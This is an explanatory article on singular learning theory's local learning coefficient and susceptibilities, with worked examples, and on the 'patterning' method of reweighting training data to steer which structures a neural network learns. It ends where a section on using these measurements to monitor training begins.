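# Using learning coefficients and susceptibilities to guide neural network training

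## What the two quantities measure

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until its answers fit a set of examples. Usually many settings of the weights fit the examples about equally well, but they may give different answers on other inputs. Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of learning for models of this kind. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed it over roughly two decades, and since about 2020 a group around the mathematician Daniel Murfet has applied it to deep learning and to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

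The group relies on two measurements. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how tightly the data constrain a trained solution. A susceptibility describes how some property of the network would respond if the training data changed slightly. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026), working at the research organisation Timaeus, reversed the susceptibility calculation to compute which training data should produce a desired change in a network. They tested this on small models. Some months later, in *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), now at Timaeus's successor Resolution, applied the method to a model with nine billion weights. If the method holds up, it offers a way to decide in advance what a network will learn from its data. Whether it does is in dispute, and much of the dispute is about what exactly the two numbers are.

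### Loss and the posterior

The loss is the number that training lowers. For a model that assigns probabilities to answers, the loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.105 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.693 for a probability of 0.5, and it grows without limit as the probability nears zero. The average over the n training examples is the training loss, Lₙ(w), where w is the model's weights. The theory is mostly about the population loss, L(w), which is the average over everything the source of the data could produce. Nobody can compute the population loss, so researchers use the training loss in its place.

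Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. Bayesian statistics keeps every setting in play and gives each a probability, high if it predicts the data well and low if it predicts them badly. This distribution over the weights is the posterior. The probability it gives to w is proportional to

prior(w) × exp(−n·Lₙ(w)),

where the prior is whatever distribution one started from before seeing data. The n in the exponent makes small differences in loss count for a great deal. Take two settings with the same prior probability whose average losses differ by 0.001. Over 10,000 examples the exponents differ by 10, so the better setting is about 22,000 times as probable as the worse one. Researchers often multiply the exponent by a further number β, the inverse temperature. With β below 1 the posterior is flatter, and settings with slightly higher loss keep a noticeable share of the probability.

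For a large network the full posterior is out of reach. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore worked with a local posterior, which adds a pull towards one trained setting w₀:

exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖²).

The last term penalises distance from w₀, and γ sets how strongly. Samples from the resulting posterior are variations on a single trained network, and they are denser where the loss is lower. In practice, researchers compute both the LLC and the susceptibilities as averages over such samples. Both quantities therefore describe the posterior, and applying them to ordinary training requires a further assumption, which Wang and Murfet acknowledge is a hypothesis and not a theorem.

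### Why neural networks are singular

Most textbook statistics concerns regular models. In a regular model, different parameters always give different predictions, and every small change in the parameters changes the predictions. For example, a straight-line fit is regular because any change to the slope or intercept moves the line. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model approaches a bell curve around the best parameters, and many familiar theorems depend on this.

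Neural networks break both conditions. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), Murfet gives the simplest reason. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, passes its input through if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into such a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function unchanged. Any other positive factor works too, so a whole curve of weight settings computes the same function. A model whose weights can vary in this way is called singular.

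Textbook methods can handle rescaling once the spare directions are removed, and Murfet calls these generic symmetries boring. The more serious difficulty is that the ways the weights can change without affecting the output depend on their current values. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and be trained on data where the correct output is always zero. Its output is correct whenever a = 0 or b = 0. At a = 0, b = 3, only b can change without causing an error. At a = b = 0, either weight can change alone, but changing both makes the product non-zero and the output wrong. The correct settings therefore form a cross, which is not a smooth curve at its centre, so the spare directions cannot be removed there in the same way.

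Large networks have the same feature, on a scale too large to draw. Murfet thinks that solutions which model the data in qualitatively different ways also differ in the amount and shape of the freedom they leave. If so, that freedom is worth measuring, because it carries information about how a network computes as well as how well it performs.

### The local learning coefficient

The LLC measures this freedom through volume. Start from a trained solution w₀ that is a local minimum of the loss. Allow the loss to rise above L(w₀) by at most ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings that stay within the allowance. Then tighten the allowance. Close to the minimum the volume follows a power law,

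V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the LLC. Halving the permitted excess loss multiplies the volume by 2 to the power of −λ. A small λ means that most of the volume survives the halving, so the solution has slack. A large λ means that nearly all of it disappears.

For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is within ε of its minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 0.200 at ε = 0.01 and 0.141 at ε = 0.005. Halving ε multiplies the length by 0.707, or 2 to the power of −1/2, so the LLC is 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the lengths at the same values of ε are 0.632 and 0.532. Their ratio is 0.841, or 2 to the power of −1/4, so the LLC is 1/4. The w⁴ interval is wider at both values and shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region within ε of the minimum is a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves its area, so the LLC is 1.

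Each squared term in the loss adds 1/2 to the LLC. A regular model with d parameters has d such terms, so its LLC is d/2 and depends only on the number of parameters. Murfet gives an example with ten weights where the loss is a sum of only eight squares. The other two weights don't affect the loss, so the LLC is 4 rather than the 5 that the parameter count would suggest. In real networks the LLC can be far below d/2, and it need not be a multiple of 1/2, as the quartic shows.

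The LLC measures more than flatness, because it can differ between minima with the same curvature. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) argues this using two losses, w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²·w₂⁴. Both have zero curvature in every direction at the origin, so no measure built from second derivatives can separate them there, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. Where the loss is quadratic in every direction, curvature affects the volume only through the constant c, as *From Global to Local* (2025) sets out. A steeper bowl has less volume at every allowance, but its volume shrinks at the same rate as the allowance is reduced.

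In general, the power law above has an extra factor, a power of −log ε whose exponent depends on a whole number called the multiplicity, but its effect is small and can usually be ignored in practice. Lau and colleagues prove a more useful property, that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates on the weights. Rescaling a ReLU neuron therefore doesn't change the LLC, though it does change several older measures based on curvature, even though the network still computes the same function.

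λ can also be understood in terms of information, as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting of the weights each time the allowed tolerance halves. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* by compressing models from Pythia, a family of open language models, in several ways. Their LLC-based estimates correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed.

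In this literature, "simple" means "has a low LLC", which can differ from the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct an example, partly in answer to a critic, Joar Skalse. Their model has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, where f₁ copies its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. Copying is the simpler function by any ordinary standard, but its LLC is 1/2 while the lookup table's is 1/16, because w⁸ hardly changes near w = 0 and so a wide range of weights reproduces the table almost exactly. The LLC therefore measures how precisely a particular architecture's weights must be set to implement a function. Lau and colleagues find their example contrived. Their intuition is that the two senses may be closer in real networks, where the weights act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made programs.

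### How the posterior trades accuracy against the LLC

Suppose two regions of weight space contain two different solutions to the same problem. To find out which one the posterior favours, one has to add up the probability over each whole region, and a broad region can beat a narrow one with a slightly better best point. Statisticians express the total as a free energy F, minus the logarithm of the region's unnormalised share of the posterior, so that a lower F means more probability. Watanabe proved that for large n

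F ≈ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n.

The λ·log n term follows from the volume law. With n examples, a setting whose average loss exceeds the minimum by more than about 1/n has lost most of its probability. The term therefore depends on the volume of settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. That volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ·log n.

With n = 10,000 examples, log n is 9.21. If solution A has an LLC of 10, solution B has an LLC of 12, and their losses are equal, then A's free energy is lower by 2 × 9.21 = 18.4. This difference is the log odds in favour of A, equivalent to odds of 100 million to one, so a difference of two in the LLC is decisive even in a network with millions of weights. This is internal model selection, in which the posterior concentrates on the solution with the lower LLC among solutions of equal loss.

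If A's loss is 0.002 higher per example, its free energy over 10,000 examples rises by 20, more than the 18.4 it gained from its lower LLC. The preference then reverses, and B leads by 1.6 in log odds, or about five to one. The two tie when A's loss is 0.00184 higher per example. The formula should not be relied on heavily this close to a tie, because it omits smaller terms, including one that grows with log log n. These could well add up to 1.6, though they are much less likely to overturn a lead of 18.4.

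The balance also depends on the amount of data, because the accuracy term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with its logarithm. With the same gap of 0.002 and 1,000 examples, the accuracy penalty on A is 2 and its advantage from the LLC is 13.8, so the posterior strongly favors A. At 100,000 examples the penalty is 200 and the advantage is 23, so A has almost no posterior probability. The penalty and the advantage are equal at around 9,100 examples. In a model with many candidate solutions, the theory therefore predicts a series of jumps as n grows, each from a cruder solution to a more accurate and more tightly constrained one. Murfet told AXRP in 2024 that his group had seen such jumps in toy systems and something like them in small language models, but that their relevance to very large models was still unclear.

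The formula implies two ways to discourage a network from learning an unwanted solution. The familiar way is to make the solution less accurate on the training data, which requires examples that the solution gets wrong. The other is to raise the solution's LLC without changing its accuracy.

### Estimating the LLC

No one can measure V(ε) directly in a network with millions of weights, but λ can be recovered from the average loss over the posterior. If the volume grows as ε^λ, then the amount of weight space with excess loss close to ε grows as ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβε), and the average of ε under the resulting distribution is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore gives λ. For the loss w², the posterior is a bell curve on which w² averages 1/(2nβ), so the product is 1/2, which is the value of λ for this loss. *Susceptibilities and Patterning*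 (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) gives the general statement, a theorem of Watanabe's that holds in the limit of large nβ.

The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced is the same recipe applied to the local posterior:

estimated λ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) over the local posterior − Lₙ(w₀)), with β = 1/log n.

The estimated LLC measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights are varied by amounts consistent with the data. This rise is multiplied by the factor nβ, which is 1,086 for n = 10,000. Suppose a trained network has a loss of 0.5000 and its variations have an average loss of 0.5092. Multiplying the difference of 0.0092 by 1,086 gives an estimated LLC of about 10. If the variations had an average loss of 0.5111, the estimate would be about 12.

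Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) samples approximately from the local posterior. It starts at the trained weights. At each step it takes a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch fastest, as in ordinary training. It also adds a small pull back towards w₀ and a random kick, whose size must match the step size, so the weights keep moving. They drift far in directions where the loss is flat and return quickly in directions where it is steep, so over time they visit each region roughly in proportion to its probability under the local posterior. To estimate the average loss under that posterior, one discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest.

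Each draw takes about as much compute as one training step, which is why the method scales to large networks. But the draws are approximate, and the estimate depends on choices such as the step size and γ that are not in the definition of the LLC.

The LLC depends on the data as well as on the network. As long as a model stays regular, its LLC is half its parameter count on any dataset, but a singular model's LLC can change with the data. Suppose a predictor has two weights, each handling one feature of the input, and the second feature never occurs in the data. Only the first weight matters, so the loss is w₁² and the LLC is 1/2. Now let a share h of the examples contain only the second feature. The loss becomes (1 − h)·w₁² + h·w₂², and the exact LLC jumps to 1 however small h is. The estimated LLC rises smoothly instead. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, it is 0.50 at h = 0, 0.83 at h = 0.001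 and 0.98 at h = 0.01, because at any finite n a very weak constraint is hard to distinguish from no constraint. The estimate therefore has a slope with respect to the data, and susceptibilities are slopes of this kind.

### Susceptibilities

The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which a material's magnetisation changes as an external field increases. For a neural network, a change in the data distribution replaces the field, and an observable replaces the magnetisation. The observable can be any function of the weights whose posterior average is of interest. Wang and colleagues use the loss on sections of a benchmark. Another observable is the excess loss L(w) − L(w₀). Its posterior average multiplied by nβ gives the LLC, so its susceptibility describes how the complexity of a solution responds to changes in the data distribution.

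To define the rate, start from the training distribution q and choose a second distribution q′, for instance one made up entirely of computer code. Mix them, with a share h of q′ and a share 1 − h of q. The posterior changes with h, and so does the average of the observable φ. The susceptibility of φ towards q′ is

χ = (1/nβ) × the derivative, at h = 0, of the posterior average of φ with respect to h.

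Dividing by nβ is a convention that tidies the next formula. The actual rate of change is nβ times χ.

Taken literally, the definition asks for a new posterior for every small change of data, which would be hopeless with thousands of changes to try. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, avoid this with an identity that physicists and Bayesian statisticians had long known. It goes as follows. Mixing in a share h of q′ changes the loss at each setting w from L(w) to L(w) + h·ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. The posterior probability of w is proportional to exp(−nβ × loss), so the mixing multiplies it by exp(−nβh·ΔL(w)). For small h this factor is close to 1 − nβh·ΔL(w). Settings that do worse than average on the new data lose probability and settings that do better gain it. After rescaling so that the probabilities again sum to one, the average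 of φ has changed by

−nβh × (average of φ·ΔL − average of φ × average of ΔL).

The bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, the standard measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Dividing by nβh gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Every average in this expression is over the original posterior, so one set of posterior samples, taken from the current network, is enough to predict the response to any small change in the data.

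To illustrate the mechanism, let q′ consist of a single training example. Then ΔL is the example's centred loss, which is its own loss minus the average loss over all the data. Suppose the observable and the centred loss take the values below in four draws, nβ is 1,000, and we move one ten-thousandth of the data's total weight onto the example.

| Draw | Observable φ | Centred loss on the example | Probability before | Probability after |
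|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.2500 | 0.2525 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.2500 | 0.2525 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2500 | 0.2475 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2500 | 0.2475 |

Because the centred losses average zero, the covariance is the average of the products of the two columns. The products are −0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the covariance is 0.1 and the susceptibility is −0.1. Upweighting the example should therefore lower the observable, and the last column confirms this. The draws with high φ also have high loss on the example, so they lose probability and the average of φ falls from 2.50 to 2.49. This matches the predicted change of 1,000 × 0.0001 × −0.1 = −0.01. If φ had been unrelated to the example's loss, the same shifts in probability would have left its average unchanged.

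For the same four draws, the prediction is less accurate if we move one hundredth of the weight onto the example, a hundred times as much as before. The formula predicts a fall to 1.50, but exact reweighting gives 1.74. A susceptibility is the slope of a curve at one point, so the linear-response approximation, which treats the curve as a straight line, is reliable only for small changes.

Much of the variation among the draws comes from flat directions in the loss. Elliott and Murfet show that in the regular case, each direction's contribution to the covariance is inversely proportional to the curvature along it. An example therefore has a large susceptibility when the network could change its answer to that example without performing much worse overall, provided the observable changes too. They also show that in this case the susceptibility agrees, to leading order, with the influence function,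 an older statistical tool for estimating the effect of a single data point. Computing an influence function directly requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which has no inverse in a singular model. The main theoretical argument for using susceptibilities is that the covariance is still well defined in such models.

### From single examples to a matrix

Singling out one training example z, as in the table, gives its per-example susceptibility,

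χ_z = −Cov(φ, loss on z − L).

χ_z is positive if giving z more weight raises the observable and negative if it lowers it. When the observable is a loss, the examples with negative values are the helpful ones. The values average zero over the training distribution, because shifting the data towards the distribution it already has changes nothing. The susceptibility towards any distribution q′ is the average of χ_z over examples drawn from q′. For example, if half the examples in a collection have χ_z = −0.1 and the other half have 0.3, the susceptibility towards that collection is 0.1. The values for all examples therefore determine the first-order response to every possible reweighting of the data.

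With several observables the values form a susceptibility matrix, one row per observable and one column per example. Here is a small one, for a training set of three equally weighted examples and two observables, the losses on two tests:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on test A | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Loss on test B | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Example 1 helps on test A but hurts on test B. Raising the weight of example 3 by 0.01 and lowering the weight of example 2 by the same amount reduces the loss on A by 0.003nβ and the loss on B by 0.001nβ, even though lowering the weight of example 2 alone would increase the loss on B.

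The practical estimate replaces the population quantities with ones computed from the training set. At each SGLD draw, one records every observable and the loss on every example, and the covariances between the observables and the losses fill the matrix. Adding an observable needs no further sampling if one can evaluate it at the existing draws. The component observables that Baker and colleagues used to study individual attention heads in a small language model are an exception. An attention head is a part of the model that carries information from one position in a text to another. For each head, the researchers took the excess loss when only that head's weights vary, so each head needs its own sampling run. They interpreted a negative susceptibility as a sign that the head helps predict the word in question, because disturbing the head in ways that raise the overall loss also tends to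 make that word less probable. They interpreted a positive susceptibility as a sign that the head suppresses the word.

Elliott and Murfet use a simulated magnet, whose internal structure is known, to illustrate why covariances between losses can reveal a system's parts and their connections. The magnet is a grid of 20 by 20 atoms, each pointing up or down, with lower energy when neighbours point the same way. They split the grid into two halves by blocking the middle column except for one gap, and let the atoms fluctuate with no field applied. Then they computed how one atom in the left half covaried with the total alignment of each half. At intermediate temperatures, its covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other, so the fluctuations alone revealed the wall. A second experiment, with six atoms and three regions, produced a matrix that showed which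 regions touched and which had a wall between them.

In the magnet, a wall can also be hard to detect at some temperatures. In the first experiment, the ratio fell towards 1 close to the critical temperature, where correlations reach across the grid, and both covariances were small at high temperature, even though the wall was there throughout. For a network, the inverse temperature β plays the corresponding role, and the experimenter has to choose it without knowing beforehand where the walls are.

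Each column of the matrix describes how one example affects the network. Patterning works in the opposite direction, starting from the desired changes in the observables and solving for the example weights that would produce them.

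## The case for steering training through its data

AI developers already change how a model behaves by changing what it trains on. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works through an intermediate step that nobody understands well. The data influence which structures form inside the network, and those structures determine how it behaves on inputs unlike its training data. If that is right, developers should measure how data affect structure. Patterning rests on the further claim that they can then invert the measurement to calculate which data to use.

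### From data to behaviour

Most alignment techniques shape a model through its training data. In instruction tuning, developers train a model further on examples of tasks with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and their preferences guide further training. Constitutional AI replaces many of those comparisons with a model's judgements, based on a written list of principles. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat all of these as changes to the data the model effectively learns from. The developer does not specify what should form inside the network in any of these techniques.

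Some evidence suggests that the structure inside a network follows patterns in its training data. Networks built only from linear layers learn the strongest correlations between input and output first. Small language models first learn which words often follow one another, then longer phrases, and only later develop the mechanisms for continuing a repeated sequence or matching brackets. This evidence comes from small or simplified networks, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet fully understands how data shapes behaviour.

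A task that Wang and Murfet use shows how a network's structure is linked to its behaviour on new inputs. The network has to judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested. The training data leave out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as ")(". The network can then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Testing it on more strings like the training ones can't show which rule it learned, but the two rules give opposite answers on the strings left out. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think aligned and misaligned solutions could be equally hard to tell apart, and conclude that standard evaluations are not enough to establish that a widely deployed system is safe.

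Two networks that answer differently must compute something different, so in a weak sense structure determines behaviour. Patterning also requires the difference to show up in averages over the local posterior. Wang and Murfet adopt this as a hypothesis called structural Bayesianism. If two networks behaved differently on new inputs but had the same posterior averages for every observable measured, patterning could not steer training towards one rather than the other.

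These methods could still be needed with much better data. Even if the intended behaviour achieved the lowest possible loss and nothing else matched it, internal model selection could still favour a cruder solution with a slightly higher loss and a lower LLC, until there were enough examples for the difference in loss to outweigh the difference in LLC. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to human values, which involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that complies on most training inputs may need far less precise weights than a solution that respects every exception and distinction. They therefore want to control the complexity of solutions as well as their accuracy. Like patterning, the argument assumes that ordinary training favours roughly the same solutions as the posterior.

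They also consider two objections. The first is that alignment can do without theory, as machine learning largely has so far. They reply with the history of the steam engine. Engineers built the early engines by tinkering, but higher pressures and temperatures caused fatal accidents, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison supports having some theory of deep learning, but not this one in particular. The second objection is that the path from data to behaviour is too complicated to understand, so the effort should go into deployment safeguards and policy. In response, they point to sparse autoencoders, which have uncovered interpretable features inside large language models. However, they concede that the level of understanding needed for safety may well be out of reach.

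### The response equation

Each entry χᵢⱼ of the susceptibility matrix, multiplied by nβ, is the rate at which example j moves observable i, and for small changes in the data these effects add up. If dqⱼ is the change in example j's share of the data, and dμᵢ is the resulting change in the average of observable i, then

dμᵢ = nβ·(χᵢ₁·dq₁ + χᵢ₂·dq₂ + …).

For all the observables at once, this is the response equation:

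dμ = nβ·χ·dq.

Elliott and Murfet call the step from dq to dμ the forward problem and identify it with interpretability. Patterning is the inverse problem of solving for dq given dμ.

In practice the researcher multiplies each example's loss by a weight,

ρⱼ = 1 + α·sⱼ,

where the numbers sⱼ add up to zero, so that the total weight stays the same, and α sets the strength of the intervention. Each example's share of the data then changes by α·sⱼ/n, and the response equation becomes dμ = αβ·χ·s. One solves χ·s = target to get the direction s, and chooses α separately. The predicted change is αβ times the target.

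Linear response justifies this only for small α. In their reward-model work, Wang and colleagues used values of α for which the linear approximation is not guaranteed to hold, and found a suitable value by trial. They think the theory gives the direction of the change but not its size.

What one can steer depends on which observables one chooses. To control a circuit in a small language model, Wang and Murfet used observables tied to individual attention heads. They see this focus on internal structure as the main difference from ordinary data curation, which usually aims at a better score. The difference is smaller in the reward-model work, where the observables are losses on a benchmark. Wang and colleagues argue that the posterior averages of these losses still carry information about how the model computes its scores, because the averages depend on the shape of the loss around the trained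 weights.

### The smallest change that meets the target

Take a training set of three examples and two observables, A and B, with these susceptibilities:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable A | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Observable B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the target is (1, 0), meaning that A should rise by one unit and B should stay the same. Many different changes to the weights on the training examples would usually achieve this, because there are far more examples than observables. Patterning picks the change with the smallest sum of squares.

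To find it, split any candidate s into two parts, one that is a combination of the rows of the matrix and one that is perpendicular to every row. The perpendicular part has no effect on any observable and only makes the change larger, so the smallest solution leaves it out. What remains has the form

s = x·(2, −1, −1) + y·(0, 1, −1),

and the target fixes x and y. The squares of A's row add up to 6 and those of B's to 2, and the products of the two rows add up to 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. The two conditions are therefore 6x = 1 and 2y = 0, and the answer is s = (1/3, −1/6, −1/6). As a check, A changes by 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1, and B by −1/6 + 1/6 = 0. For the target (0, 1), the same steps give (0, 1/2, −1/2). Both answers add up to zero without any further adjustment, because the rows do.

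With any number of observables, provided no row is a combination of the others, the same reasoning gives

s = χᵀ·(χχᵀ)⁻¹·target,

where χᵀ is the matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The factor in front of the target is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of χ. The table χχᵀ holds the sums of squares and products of the rows, and inverting it corrects for overlap between the observables.

If only A mattered, one could also raise A by one unit by moving 1/3 of a weight from example 2 to example 1. The squares of that change add up to 2/9 instead of 1/6, and it lowers B by 1/3. The linear approximation works better for small changes, and Wang and Murfet hope that small changes will also leave most of the network as it was. The method doesn't guarantee this, because it minimises the change in the data, and a modest change in the data can have a large effect on something that isn't among the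 observables. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of side effect when accuracy fell sharply on one group of safety questions that their first target had not singled out.

### Data patterns and the structures they move

In the table, A and B respond to separate patterns in the data, but observables more often overlap. Suppose the researcher had instead measured observables F and G, with rows (2, 0, −2) and (2, −2, 0). Increasing the weight on example 1 and decreasing it on the other two, in the proportions (2, −1, −1), raises F and G by 6 each. Moving weight from example 3 to example 2, in the proportions (0, 1, −1), raises F by 2 and lowers G by 2. These two changes to the data are independent, and they move F and G together or in opposite directions.

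The singular value decomposition finds such pairs for any matrix. It writes χ as a sum of terms

σ·u·vᵀ,

where v is a pattern of weights over the examples, u is a combination of observables, and σ is a positive number giving the strength of the coupling. Wang and Murfet call the v's principal data patterns and the u's principal structures. The patterns are all perpendicular to one another and have length one, and so are the structures. A change in the data along one pattern therefore moves only the structure paired with it, by σ times the size of the change. For F and G the couplings are 3.46 for moving together and 2 for moving apart.

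To reach a target, we break it down into the structures, divide each part by its σ, and add up the paired data patterns in those amounts. For example, raising F by one unit while holding G fixed combines two changes: raising both by half a unit, and raising F by half a unit while lowering G by the same amount. The first requires a weight change of (1/6, −1/12, −1/12) and the second (0, 1/4, −1/4), for a total of (1/6, 1/6, −1/3).

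The calculation is simplest when the target is a single structure, because the answer is then the pattern paired with that structure. In the language model that Wang and Murfet studied, the second-strongest pattern distinguishes text with repeated sequences from other text. Its paired structure contrasts the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated sequences, with the rest of the model. They reweighted the text along that pattern, and the circuit formed earlier when they aimed to strengthen it and hardly formed at all when they aimed to weaken it.

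Dividing by σ means that moving weakly coupled structures takes large weight changes. If B's row were (0, 0.1, −0.1) instead of (0, 1, −1), the target (0, 1) would require a weight change of (0, 5, −5), ten times as large. With α = 1, the three examples would get weights of 1, 6 and −4, and the negative weight would train the network to get example 3 wrong. A smaller α avoids this but moves the observable by only a fraction of the requested amount. The induction circuit is fairly weakly coupled. Its pattern accounted for about 2.2 per cent of the variation in the original model's susceptibilities, while the dominant pattern accounted for about 96 per cent. Since variation is proportional to the square of σ, the induction circuit's coupling is roughly 6.5 times weaker than the dominant pattern's.

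Small values of σ also magnify measurement errors. If B's true row is (0, 0.1, −0.1) but noise halves the estimate, the computed weight change doubles. Elliott and Murfet recommend replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + r), where r is a small positive constant, which is called ridge regularisation. With r = 0.02, the weight change for observable A shrinks by 0.3 per cent and the change for the weak version of B shrinks by half. This makes the intervention less sensitive to noise, but by design it falls short of the target wherever the coupling is weak.

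Some combinations of changes in A, B and F can't be reached by any reweighting. F's row is the sum of A's and B's, so F always changes by the sum of the changes in A and B, and no reweighting can raise A by one unit while holding both B and F fixed. The pseudo-inverse still gives the closest answer in squared error, a weight change of (2/9, −5/18, 1/18), which raises A by only 2/3, lowers B by 1/3 and raises F by 1/3. A researcher who didn't multiply this answer back through χ would not notice the shortfall. New data can sometimes help, because every new example adds a column to the matrix, and F might respond to it differently from A and B combined.

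### Choosing between two solutions

The bracket task shows how patterning could affect which solution a network learns, as well as how strongly a circuit develops. Both rules have almost no loss on every training example, so reweighting the examples can't make one rule noticeably more accurate than the other on the training data. But reweighting can change the rules' LLCs, and at equal loss the posterior puts more probability on the rule with the lower LLC.

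Suppose the goal is a network that checks the nesting. Wang and Murfet start from trained networks that use each rule and sample variations around them. The observable near each solution is the excess loss, which tracks the LLC. The result is a matrix with two rows, χ_N for the nesting rule and χ_C for the counting rule. The target is (−1, 1), which means lowering the LLC for nesting and raising it for counting.

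The smallest solution is again a combination of the rows, s = x·χ_N + y·χ_C. Let a be the sum of the squares of χ_N, d the sum of the squares of χ_C, and b the sum of the products of the two. The target requires

a·x + b·y = −1 and b·x + d·y = 1,

and solving these gives

s = [(a + b)·χ_C − (b + d)·χ_N] / (ad − b²).

Wang and Murfet simplify this by assuming that the rows are perpendicular (b = 0) and equally long (a = d), which makes the answer (χ_C − χ_N)/a. Each example's weight then changes in proportion to its susceptibility gap, the difference between its effects on the two LLCs. An example gains weight if it complicates counting more than nesting and loses weight if it does the opposite.

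When the two rows have equal length (a = d), the general formula reduces to (χ_C − χ_N)/(a − b), so an overlap between them changes the size of the weight change but not its direction. With the rows of F and G standing in for χ_N and χ_C, a and d are 8, b is 4, and the weight change is (0, −1/2, 1/2). Example 1 keeps its weight because it affects both LLCs equally. The method works poorly when almost every example affects the two solutions in the same way, because b is then close to a and separating the solutions takes a very large change in the data.

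When χ_N and χ_C differ in length, the gap χ_C − χ_N is only a rough guide. If χ_N is (2, −1, −1) and χ_C is (0, 1, −1), the exact answer is (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), but the gap is (−2, 2, 0). Following the gap would still favour nesting, but it would lower the LLC of nesting by three units for every unit it added to the LLC of counting, whereas the target called for equal amounts.

Wang and Murfet used the gap to identify informative kinds of example, generated more of them and retrained. The share of networks using each rule shifted in the intended direction, although in one of the two cases the LLCs did not move as predicted. The derivation also requires measuring both solutions, so it can't be done without a trained network that implements the unwanted one.

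### Reweighting once or throughout training

Wang and Murfet describe two ways to apply the method. In the one-off form, researchers train a network, measure its susceptibilities, compute data weights from them, and retrain from the start with those weights fixed. In the online form, they would measure susceptibilities repeatedly during a single run and adjust the data as structures emerge. Wang and Murfet tested only the one-off form, as did the later reward-model experiments, and left the online form to future work. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have demonstrated it.

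The response equation describes how the posterior around a finished network would shift after a small change in the data. One-off patterning uses the resulting data weights to train a new network, which has none of the measured structures yet and may reach a very different solution. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining on the corrected data finds a better solution, and Wang and colleagues treat this as a claim to be tested.

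Adjusting the data during training would follow the equation more closely, because researchers could measure the slope again after each small change instead of relying on the first measurement for a large one. They could also choose when to intervene. Wang and Murfet compare this to embryos, in which a small chemical change at the right time can have a large effect on what a cell becomes. They suggest that it might be enough to intervene during short critical periods and train on the original data the rest of the time.

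The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model, and an online method would have to repeat at least part of that work many times. Wang and Murfet expect that gentler adjustments would need fewer measurements, and that a second model could learn to predict susceptibilities. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning poses a further difficulty, because the model's actions affect the data it learns from. The equations above assume a fixed set of examples.

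### Who is pursuing it

Most of this work came out of Timaeus, with collaborators at several universities. In 2026 Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and other Timaeus researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution, a nonprofit that first launched as Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, is among the founders. Later that year Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on the organisation's computing needs.

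The money funds a broad portfolio of alignment research, so it is not a measure of anyone's confidence in patterning. In its launch announcement, Resolution describes its projects as bets that could all fail. It expects singular learning theory to supply at most "the knobs" (when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour), but not "the settings for those knobs" (what the behaviour should be). In patterning, the settings are the target, which the mathematics takes as given. Resolution hopes to get the settings from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

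## The case for using the measurements to monitor training

Monitoring a training run is less demanding than patterning, which works only if researchers can invert the susceptibility matrix accurately and the resulting data weights still have the intended effect after retraining. A developer monitoring training only needs a measurement to change when the network reorganises itself, or to rank two networks correctly by how tightly their data constrain them.

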